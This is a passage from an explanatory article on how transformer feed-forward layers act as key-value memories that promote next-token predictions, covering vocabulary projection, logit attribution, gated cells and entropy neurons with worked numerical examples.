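# How feed-forward layers in language models store and write token predictions, and how this is tested and inspected

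## How a transformer turns text into a next-token prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different places in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each place separately. The feed-forward parts hold most of the stack's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but for several years researchers studied attention far more closely.

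Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that feed-forward layers work as a memory in which each hidden unit detects some pattern in the text and then raises or lowers the scores of particular next words. This proposal is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Understanding the proposal and how to test it first requires knowing how the model is built.

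### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the architecture, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. The model uses a table to replace each token with its embedding, a vector (list) of $d$ numbers. The original model had $d = 512$; in large models $d$ can be in the tens of thousands. The original model also added a vector encoding each token's position to its embedding, so that the network could use word order.

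The model now has one vector per token position, and each layer modifies those vectors. The 2017 design had two stacks, an encoder for the sentence to be translated and a decoder for the translation. Models such as GPT-3 keep only the decoder stack, in which each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token.

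Attention is the only part of the layer that carries information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position it has access to, which scores how well the two match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by a fourth matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that the weights determine only where a head takes information from, and that one can separately study how the value and output matrices determine what it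 copies and in what form.

### The feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer takes the vector at one position and ignores all the others. It applies the same weights at every position, though each layer of the stack has its own. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, and leaving out the constant bias terms,

$$FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})V$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector of $d$ numbers. $K$ is a matrix with $d_m$ rows, each of length $d$. The superscript $\top$ means that the rows of $K$ become columns, so $xK^{\top}$ is a list of $d_m$ dot products, one between $x$ and each row of $K$. The function $f$ is a non-linearity applied to each of these numbers separately. In the classic design it is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. $V$ is a second matrix of the same shape as $K$, and multiplying by it gives a vector of $d$ numbers again. The inner width $d_m$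 is usually four times $d$. In the original model, $d_m$ is 2,048 and $d$ is 512.

Writing the product out row by row gives the form that the memory account relies on:

$$FF(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Row $i$ of $K$ is the key $k_i$ and row $i$ of $V$ is the value $v_i$. Together they form one memory cell (many authors call this a "neuron"). The memory coefficient $m_i$ measures how strongly the cell is active on this input. If the dot product of $x$ and $k_i$ is negative, ReLU sets the coefficient to zero and the cell contributes nothing. Otherwise, the layer adds the cell's value, scaled by the coefficient.

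The words "key" and "value" mean different things in attention heads and feed-forward layers. An attention head computes its keys and values from each input text, while a feed-forward layer's keys and values are weights that stay the same for every text once training ends.

Many recent models use a gated version of this layer, as described in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). A gated layer has a third matrix, and each coefficient is the product of two terms, one from the key and one from the matching row of the third matrix. The output is still a weighted sum of values, but a coefficient can now be strongly negative, in which case the cell subtracts a multiple of its value.

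Attention has four matrices (query, key, value and output), each $d$ by $d$ when all heads are counted together, for a total of $4d^2$ weights. The feed-forward layer has two matrices of $d$ by $4d$, for a total of $8d^2$ weights, which is two-thirds of the $12d^2$ weights in the two combined. At $d = 512$, attention has 1,048,576 weights and the feed-forward layer has 2,097,152.

Geva and colleagues say that feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of a model's parameters, which is a little imprecise. The ratio leaves out the token tables at either end of the network and assumes a decoder-only stack with an inner width of exactly $4d$. In the 2017 translation model, feed-forward layers hold roughly 25 million of the 65 million parameters. Their share is smaller there because the decoder layers have a second attention part and the token table holds about 19 million parameters. Gated feed-forward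 layers have three matrices, so their share has to be calculated separately.

### The residual stream

Each of a layer's two parts computes an output and adds it to the vector it receives. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

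One complication is normalisation, which keeps the numbers at a workable scale. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; a common substitute, RMSNorm, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream itself after every addition. Current models mostly normalise only the copy that each part reads, and leave the stream alone:

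$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + FF(\text{Norm}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

In this arrangement, a layer's contribution is the stream after it minus the stream before it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures these contributions in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Relative to the stream, they shrink sharply around the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers.

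A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many cells as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many cells as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above contain as many again. The stream has too few dimensions to keep the outputs of all these cells separate, so they overlap, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting them.

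### From the final vector to a probability

After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, the token's logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_w}}{\sum_j e^{\text{logit}_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. So only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 3 higher is about 20 times as likely. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) notes, the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between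 their log probabilities. It also corresponds to a fixed direction in the residual stream, found by subtracting one token's column of $U$ from the other's.

A transformer with no layers would embed a token and immediately unembed it, so the best it could do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. In a full-sized model, this direct path still contributes one of the many terms that make up the prediction, and the layers contribute the rest.

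### Why additivity matters

The final vector is a sum, and multiplying by the unembedding preserves sums. One can therefore split a token's logit into a separate term for each component. Leaving normalisation aside, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the logit of a token $w$ as

$$\text{logit}_w = x^0 \cdot U_w + \sum_l a^l \cdot U_w + \sum_l o^l \cdot U_w$$

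where $x^0$ is the embedding, $a^l$ and $o^l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$, and $U_w$ is the column of the unembedding for $w$. The feed-forward output is itself a sum over cells, so the split can go further: cell $i$ adds $m_i(v_i \cdot U_w)$ to the logit of $w$. The bracketed part involves only weights. Anyone with the model's weights can compute it before running the model on any text, and can rank the whole vocabulary by it.

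A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and currently holds $(1, 2)$, and the vocabulary has two tokens, "tea" with column $(1, 1)$ and "coffee" with column $(1, 0)$. The logits so far are 3 for "tea" and 1 for "coffee", which gives "tea" a probability of about 88%. Now add a feed-forward layer with three cells:

| Cell | Key | Dot product with (1, 2) | Coefficient | Value | Effect on "tea" | Effect on "coffee" |
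|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (0, −1) | −3 | 0 |

The layer adds $(2, -3)$ to the stream, which becomes $(3, -1)$. The logits are now 2 for "tea" and 3 for "coffee", so "coffee" leads with a probability of about 73%. Cell 1 raised both logits equally, which left the probabilities unchanged. Cell 2 has by far the largest value vector, but it was inactive. Cell 3 caused the whole reversal by lowering the logit for "tea", without raising the one for "coffee".

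Real models have that final normalisation, and *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include it in the sum. RMSNorm multiplies the final vector by a scale, and applying the same scale to each term of the sum makes the split exact again for that input. But the scale depends on the whole final vector. If one layer had written something else, the scale would have changed, and so would every other layer's term, so the terms are not independent in the way the formula suggests.

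Researchers call this method direct logit attribution, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies it to individual attention heads and cells. A lens, by contrast, decodes the running total at an intermediate layer instead of one component's share of it. Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. A cell in an early layer may have little direct effect on any logit but still matter a great deal because later layers read what it writes, and the attribution misses this indirect effect.

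Direct logit attribution can also overstate a component's effect. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear out what earlier layers had written. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) confirmed this in a four-layer transformer, identifying heads that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. The total is still right, because the removal appears as a negative term elsewhere in the sum. But an analyst who looks only at the earlier head will credit it with an effect that never reached the output.

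### Where the memory idea came from

The comparison with memory is older than the transformer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a question-answering network that stored each sentence of a short story as two vectors, one for matching and one for output. The network scored every matching vector by its dot product with the question, used softmax to turn the scores into weights, and added the weighted sum of the output vectors to its running state. It did this up to three times. In an appendix to a version of the 2017 transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues observed that a feed-forward layer has nearly the same formula, with trained weights in place of stored sentences and ReLU in place of softmax. When they replaced their feed-forward layers with attention over trained keys and values, keeping the parameter count equal, translation quality hardly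 changed (25.5 and 25.9 in two variants, against 25.8 for the original, on the standard BLEU score). Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention layer a bank of trained key-value pairs instead. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their 114-million-parameter model matched a 209-million-parameter transformer. Without either the feed-forward layers or the bank, performance was poor.

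A bank of key-value pairs can therefore do the feed-forward layer's job. As Geva and colleagues remarked, this reveals little about what an ordinary feed-forward layer does, so from 2020 they examined what the keys respond to and what the values encode in a trained 16-layer model with 65,536 cells. They were right to look at the contents, because the key-value formula applies too broadly to settle the question. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory of its training inputs plus its starting weights, a result with roots in the 1960s. If nearly everything in a neural network can be written as a memory, calling the feed-forward layer one is informative only when its individual cells hold something recognisable.

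Three questions remain about any given cell: what activates it, what it writes to the residual stream, and whether the model relies on it. We can begin to answer the first two by observation, running text through the model and reading off coefficients and weights. The third requires intervention, which means altering the network and seeing what changes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat this as a separate class of method. A cell may respond to a clear pattern and promote a fitting word, yet removing it may not change the prediction, because other cells also promote that word or a later layer cancels what the cell wrote.

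## What activates a single memory cell and which tokens it promotes

As Geva and colleagues point out, a feed-forward layer differs from the key-value memories that preceded the transformer only in its non-linearity. With MN for the older memory, the two formulas are

$$MN(x) = \text{softmax}(xK^{\top})V, \qquad FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})V$$

In a softmax memory the weights sum to one, so a cell can gain weight only if other cells lose it, and the output is always a weighted average of the values. In a feed-forward layer each coefficient depends only on the input and the cell's own key. Suppose an input has a dot product of 1 with each of two keys. A softmax memory with just these two cells gives each a weight of one half, and doubling the input doesn't change the weights. A ReLU layer gives each a coefficient of 1, and doubling the input doubles both coefficients. If no key matches, a ReLU layer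 can also leave every cell inactive. Researchers can therefore study what activates a cell without tracking the rest of its layer.

### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues studied a 247-million-parameter model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They sampled 160 keys, 10 at random from each of the model's 16 layers. For each key, they computed the memory coefficient on every prefix of every training sentence (the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. A graduate student in language processing then read each key's 25 prefixes, noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of them, and labelled each pattern as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

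The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, often just a shared last word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. A key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases". A key in layer 13 responded to prefixes that end partway through a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

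One fully annotated key, from layer 5, shows what a "pattern" is. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end with the word "press". Some are about pressing a button in a video game, others about a press conference, and one about a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. The annotator recorded two patterns, "ends with the word 'press'" and "press/news related". Three prefixes fitted neither. Two of those end with "switched", but a pattern needed at least three occurrences. So this key responds mainly to the letters "press", whatever the word means in context, and a little to something else.

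Geva and colleagues also tested the split between shallow and semantic layers without annotators. They took 1,600 keys, removed the first, the last or a random token from each key's top 50 prefixes, and measured how much the coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed the coefficient more than removing the first did, but this effect was smaller in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This is consistent with lower keys matching the latest word and upper keys matching the topic.

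The study examines only the 25 prefixes that activate each cell most strongly. Every token in the corpus ends one prefix, so these are about one prefix in four million. But on a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's cells have a positive coefficient, so the average cell is active on at least a tenth of all text. Most of these activations are weaker, and what a cell responds to at those levels could be quite different from what the top 25 suggest.

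### How top examples can mislead

Geva and colleagues reasoned that a pattern shared by three prefixes was strong evidence about the key, because prefixes drawn at random would be unlikely to share one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested a similar idea on BERT, an earlier transformer that encodes whole sentences. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 14% of the sets drawn at random and in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a given neuron. This supports the reasoning, but both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets made by picking a random direction in the model's vector space and collecting the ten sentences furthest along it.

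The patterns also changed with the corpus. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 of BERT's last layer was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described dated historical events, and on novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. It places similar sentences close together, and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be near each other and have something in common, even if the direction itself has no meaning.

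The result does not carry over directly to memory cells. Bolukbasi and colleagues' "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector, whereas a memory cell is a unit inside the feed-forward layer. ReLU acts on each cell separately, so a cell's key has a role in the computation that a random direction lacks. But the geometric explanation applies to any direction, including keys. A pattern in the top 25 prefixes shows that the key points toward a coherent region of text, but not that the cell's activity means the same thing elsewhere. The prefixes also all come from WikiText-103, a single corpus with a single style.

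Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that cells tied to one particular next token should be less prone to the illusion, because predicting that token is the same task in any context. For each cell it examines, the prompts that activated the cell most came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. This is a modest test, and the paper concedes that the illusion could persist for a cell that peaked only in, say, ordinary prose. The argument also points to better evidence, which is a match between the word a cell's value promotes and what its key responds to, since two separate sets of weights then support the same interpretation.

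### Whether the value predicts what follows the pattern

Vocabulary projection means multiplying a value by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. Geva and colleagues applied softmax to the resulting scores to get a probability distribution. The probabilities mean little, because the coefficient scales the value when the model runs, but any positive coefficient leaves the ranking of tokens the same.

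In layers 1 to 10, the value's top-ranked token almost never matched the word that followed the prefix that most strongly activated its key. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 268,000 words would be right 0.0004% of the time, so 3.5% is roughly 9,000 times chance.

In a layer of 4,096 cells, a 3.5% match rate means that about 140 cells pass the test and about 3,950 fail. The test is strict, because a value that ranks "coffee" first and "tea" second fails if the prefix that most strongly activates the cell continues with "tea". A more lenient measure, how high the value ranks the true next word, improves gradually through the layers. But the chance level of one in 268,000 is too easy to beat, because some words are thousands of times more common than others. A value that ranked "the" first would match far more often than that even if it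 had no connection to its key.

Geva and colleagues examined the 100 values whose distributions were the most concentrated on one token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, at least one of the corresponding key's top 50 prefixes continued with the value's top token. Some of these cells look like clear examples of memory. One promotes "part", and 92% of its key's top prefixes continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". Another promotes "each", with 68%. But requiring only one match is a lenient test. The 46 include a cell for "jail" that matches only two of its 50 prefixes, and the other 54 cells, also among the most promising in the model, had no match.

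I think these figures are good evidence that some cells in the upper layers link a pattern directly to its next word, but they aren't evidence that the typical cell does. Geva and colleagues suggest that values in the lower layers may be written in a different space from the one the unembedding decodes. If so, projecting them would be little evidence of whether lower-layer cells make the same link.

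A stricter control would shuffle the cells, pairing each key with another cell's value, to see whether the true pairs stand out. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) applied this control to the geometry of the weights and found that the true pairs do stand out. They trained ungated models of up to 405 million parameters and computed a statistic of how each layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In every trained model, the statistic was higher for the real pairing than for any of 999 shuffled ones. They also shuffled the values partway through training. As training continued, each key's new value moved back toward its original one, while the keys barely changed.

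The relation they found between the two is a strange one for a memory, however. In 83% of the cells of their largest model, the value points against the direction that activates the cell, in the sense that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. At the start of training the figure is half, as one would expect by chance. Such a cell partly cancels the very thing it responded to. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces this.
 
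### How a cell changes a token's probability

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what adding a value does to the probabilities. Write $e_w$ for the unembedding vector of token $w$, and leave normalisation aside. The cell adds $m\,(e_w \cdot v)$ to the token's logit $e_w \cdot x$, and this addition becomes a multiplication once softmax exponentiates the result:

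$$\exp(e_w \cdot x + m\, e_w \cdot v) = \exp(e_w \cdot x) \times \exp(m\, e_w \cdot v)$$

So a cell multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by $\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v)$. The dot product $e_w \cdot v$ gives each token a score that is fixed once training ends, and these scores determine which tokens the cell favours over others. The coefficient $m$ determines how strongly it favours them, and it changes with the input but is the same for every token. For a cell in the last layer, this describes the effect on the model's prediction directly, while for an earlier cell it describes the effect on the distribution one would get by decoding the residual stream at that depth.

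Geva and colleagues add that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it. That is true only before the final division by the total. The new probability is

$$p'_w = p_w \times \frac{\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v)}{\sum_j p_j \exp(m\, e_j \cdot v)}$$

The denominator is the average of the factors, weighted by the current probabilities. A token's probability rises only if its factor is above this average.

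In a small example, the vocabulary has four tokens, the stream has three dimensions, and the current vector is $x = (1, 1, 0)$. Cell A has the key $(1, 0, 0)$ and the value $(3, 0, 1)$. Cell B has the key $(0, 1, 0)$ and the value $(0, 3, 1)$. Each key has a dot product of 1 with $x$, so both coefficients are 1. The table shows the effect of each cell acting alone.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit from $x$ | Score from A | Score from B | Probability before | After A alone | After B alone |
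|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 70% | 3% |
| coffee | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 30% | 3% | 70% |
| soup | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| car | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 11% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Cell A promotes "tea" and cell B promotes "coffee". Each also gives "soup" a score of 2, which multiplies its unnormalised probability by about 7.4. The probability of "soup" still falls from 30% to 26%, because the average factor is about 8.5. Cell A gives "coffee" a score of zero, and "coffee" drops from 30% to 3%. A value's top tokens are therefore candidates for promotion, and which of them gain probability depends on what the model was already predicting.

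### Whether the promoted words have something in common

Checking a value against a single next word could miss that it promotes a group of related words. In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues therefore ignored the keys and tested whether each value's top tokens were related. They used the same WikiText-103 model, now called WikiLM, and the 12-layer GPT-2, an openly available model from OpenAI. They sampled 10 values per layer, which gave 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2. Annotators read each value's 30 top-scoring tokens and identified concepts shared by at least four of them. Annotating one value took 8.5 minutes on average.

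In WikiLM 55.1% of the top tokens fitted a concept, and in GPT-2 37% did, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values. The gap is wider than it looks, because the concepts in WikiLM's random vectors were all groups of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the real values' top tokens belonged to a semantic concept, against 4% for the random vectors. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. Another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and "where", and a WikiLM value promoted adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly".

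These concepts appeared at every depth, including the lower layers, where the earlier study had found almost no agreement between values and next words. The two results are compatible because a value in layer 3 that promotes words for food and drink may be adding the information that the text is about food, which later layers can use, rather than predicting that the next word is a food. The 2022 results therefore support the weaker and broader claim that many values encode a recognisable group of words, whether or not one of them comes next.

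Nearly half of WikiLM's top tokens and almost two-thirds of GPT-2's fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some concepts, because they had to work out what the tokens in a list had in common without seeing any context. Some tokens were word fragments or homonyms, and others required specialist knowledge ("villages in Europe near rivers"). That explanation is plausible, but people also see patterns that aren't there, since annotators fitted 16% and 22.7% of the top tokens from random vectors to a concept.

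Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use kurtosis instead of an annotator. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, so it is high when a vector gives extreme scores to a few tokens and ordinary scores to the rest. Earlier researchers had picked out cells in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that strongly promote a single concept. The median kurtosis of these cells was higher than that of 90% of randomly chosen cells from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. In a related OLMo model, the kurtosis of the cells rose sharply early in training, so high kurtosis is learned. Kurtosis is therefore a quick way to find the cells worth reading, though the comparison also implies that most cells are less clear-cut than the well-known examples.

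Many cells mix unrelated meanings, so Avrahamy and colleagues split the weights of a single cell into several high-kurtosis directions. They had a language model describe each direction from its top tokens and its top-activating text, then merged the descriptions. In head-to-head comparisons, the merged descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based only on the cell's top-activating text, which is some evidence that top examples give an incomplete picture.

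### Gated cells can reverse what a value promotes

The studies from 2020 and 2022 used layers with ReLU or its smooth variant GELU. In those layers a coefficient is positive or close to zero, so a cell either promotes its top tokens or does very little. In the gated layers of most current models, usually SwiGLU, coefficients can also be well below zero. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) shows that gated layers also have the key-value form, so the scaling factor still applies.

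Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, work out when the coefficient of a SwiGLU cell turns negative. With gate weights $g$ and input weights $u$, it is

$$m = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot u), \qquad \text{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Swish (also called SiLU) is close to $t$ for large positive $t$ and close to zero for large negative $t$. In between it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The second factor, $x \cdot u$, passes through no non-linearity and can have either sign. These cases follow:

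| $x \cdot g$ | Swish | $x \cdot u$ | Coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 | adds the value strongly |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts the value strongly |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracts a little of the value |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 | adds a little of the value |
| −8 | −0.003 | ±2 | about 0 | next to nothing |

Suppose cell A from the example above were gated and had a coefficient of −1. Its scores would change sign, to −3 for "tea", −2 for "soup" and +1 for "car". "Tea" would fall from 30% to 2%, and "car" would rise from 11% to 46%, although it is last in the value's ranking.

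For a gated cell, then, the top of the ranking has no priority over the bottom. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the cell's behaviour unchanged, so one could swap the "promoted" and "suppressed" lists of a cell in any gated model without changing the model's outputs. To describe a gated cell, one has to look at both ends of the ranking and match each end to the texts on which the coefficient has the corresponding sign.

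Gerstner and Schütze examined what activates six cells in OLMo-7B and which tokens they promote, using 20 million tokens of the model's training data. One cell in layer 30 promotes "when" if its coefficient is negative, which happens when the residual stream represents time-related words but not yet "when" itself. If the time-related words are absent too, the coefficient is positive and the cell suppresses "when" further. Another cell, in layer 31, usually suppresses "again". But on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate value is slightly below zero. Swish then gives a small negative output, which flips the sign of the coefficient, so the cell reinforces "again" instead. Many researchers had treated Swish and GELU as smooth versions of ReLU, but this cell relies on a negative output that ReLU can't produce.

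The second input vector can make a cell more selective. In most cells $g$ and $u$ are nearly perpendicular, yet in several of the six cases both respond to the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third: $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with $(1, 1)$. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) A cell with one key responds to everything on one side of a plane, which is half of the space, while a cell that needs both products to be clearly positive responds only within a quarter of it. One such cell promotes "well" and reached its highest coefficient on an "Oh" that continued as "Oh, well". Gerstner and Schütze chose the six cells because they expected them to be interpretable, and all six come from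 the last few layers, so these cases illustrate what gated cells can do rather than what most of them do.

They surveyed the weights of every cell in 12 gated models. In all 12, the median cosine similarity between $u$ and $v$ is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. When the gate is open, a cell with a positive similarity strengthens the direction it reads, and one with a negative similarity weakens that direction. In the ungated models that Oh and colleagues studied, cells instead weaken the direction they read in most layers. Findings about cells in GPT-2 may therefore not hold for Llama.

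On most tokens, even the strengthening cells weaken the direction they read. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured ten gated models and found that 62% to 83% of gates are closed at any given token, meaning that $x \cdot g$ is zero or negative. A closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple of $x \cdot u$, so a cell that adds the direction it reads when its gate is open subtracts a little of that direction when the gate is closed. Each leak is tiny, but there are thousands per layer, and together they weaken much of what earlier layers wrote. Top-activating examples don't show this because they come from the minority of tokens where the gate is wide open.

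### Cells that vocabulary projection misses

Some cells matter a great deal to the output even though their values promote no particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies cells in the last layer of GPT-2 that have unusually large values but hardly affect the logits. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so a cell should keep a large value only if it is useful.

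GPT-2's stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding gives almost no weight to about a dozen of them, so whatever a cell writes there has almost no direct effect on any logit. But it makes the vector longer, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number. This shrinks the logits toward zero and reduces the differences between them, which flattens the distribution. The order of the tokens stays nearly the same, but the model becomes less confident. Stolfo and colleagues call cells that work this way entropy neurons, after entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

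We can add such a cell to the worked example by giving the stream a fourth dimension in which every token's unembedding vector has a zero. After cell A alone, the stream is $(4, 1, 1, 0)$. If we now include RMSNorm, "tea" has a probability of 51% and "soup" 32%. Now let a cell C add $(0, 0, 0, 6)$. Its vocabulary projection is zero for every token, so a list of its top tokens would be meaningless. But C also makes the stream vector 1.7 times as long, so RMSNorm shrinks every logit by the same factor. "Tea" drops to 41% but is still the most likely token, while "car" doubles from 5% to 10%.

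To test whether real cells work this way, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a cell's coefficient at its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its scale frozen. The two measurements barely differed for 100 randomly chosen cells. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale frozen. Stolfo and colleagues found similar cells in models up to Llama 2 7B. When a text repeats an earlier passage, these cells make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it stops.

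Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons push the prediction toward or away from the language's overall word frequencies, which a model relies on when it has little other information. Vocabulary projection captures this effect, but the top-ranked tokens would be very common or very rare ones with no shared meaning. The pattern is visible only when one compares scores across the whole vocabulary with word frequencies.

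A study by Oh and colleagues suggests that vocabulary projection misses many more cells than the few that regulate confidence. For every cell in three copies of their 405-million-parameter model, they measured how much the cell changes the next-token logits when it is active. They counted an effect as visible if it exceeded a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. Only one cell in twelve met this threshold, and they conclude that vocabulary projection describes only that fraction of cells. Five out of six of the cells that met it were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven cells in ten fell below the threshold and instead wrote against the direction that had activated them, a change that the keys of later layers then responded to.

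That conclusion depends on the chosen threshold and on the use of a fairly small ungated model. A cell that moves a logit by a tenth of the gap fails the test, but ten such cells moving it in the same direction would close the gap.

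## How many cells and layers combine into one prediction

In the example with "tea", "coffee" and "soup", cells A and B both have a coefficient of 1 on the same input, so the layer adds both of their values at once. The stream moves from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(4, 4, 2)$. Each token's new logit is its old logit plus its scores from the two cells:

| Token | Logit before | Score from A | Score from B | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
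|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 30% | 21% |
| coffee | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 21% |
| soup | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 30% | 58% |
| car | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 11% | 0.05% |

"Soup" becomes the most probable token, although A ranks "tea" first and B ranks "coffee" first. Each cell alone lowers the probability of "soup", but together they nearly double it because their factors multiply. "Tea" gets a factor of about 20 from A and 1 from B, for a product of about 20, while "soup" gets about 7.4 from each, for a product of about 55. A token with moderate factors from several cells can therefore become more probable than one with a large factor from a single cell. A list of each cell's top token would omit "soup".

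### Within one layer

Geva and colleagues measured how often this happens in their 16-layer Wikipedia model, using 4,000 random prefixes from text outside the training set. On a typical prefix, 10% to 50% of the cells in each layer were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000 cells, with a dip toward layer 10. They then projected each layer's whole output onto the vocabulary and compared its top token with the top token of every value in that layer. In every layer, the output's top token matched none of the values' top tokens in at least about 68% of cases.

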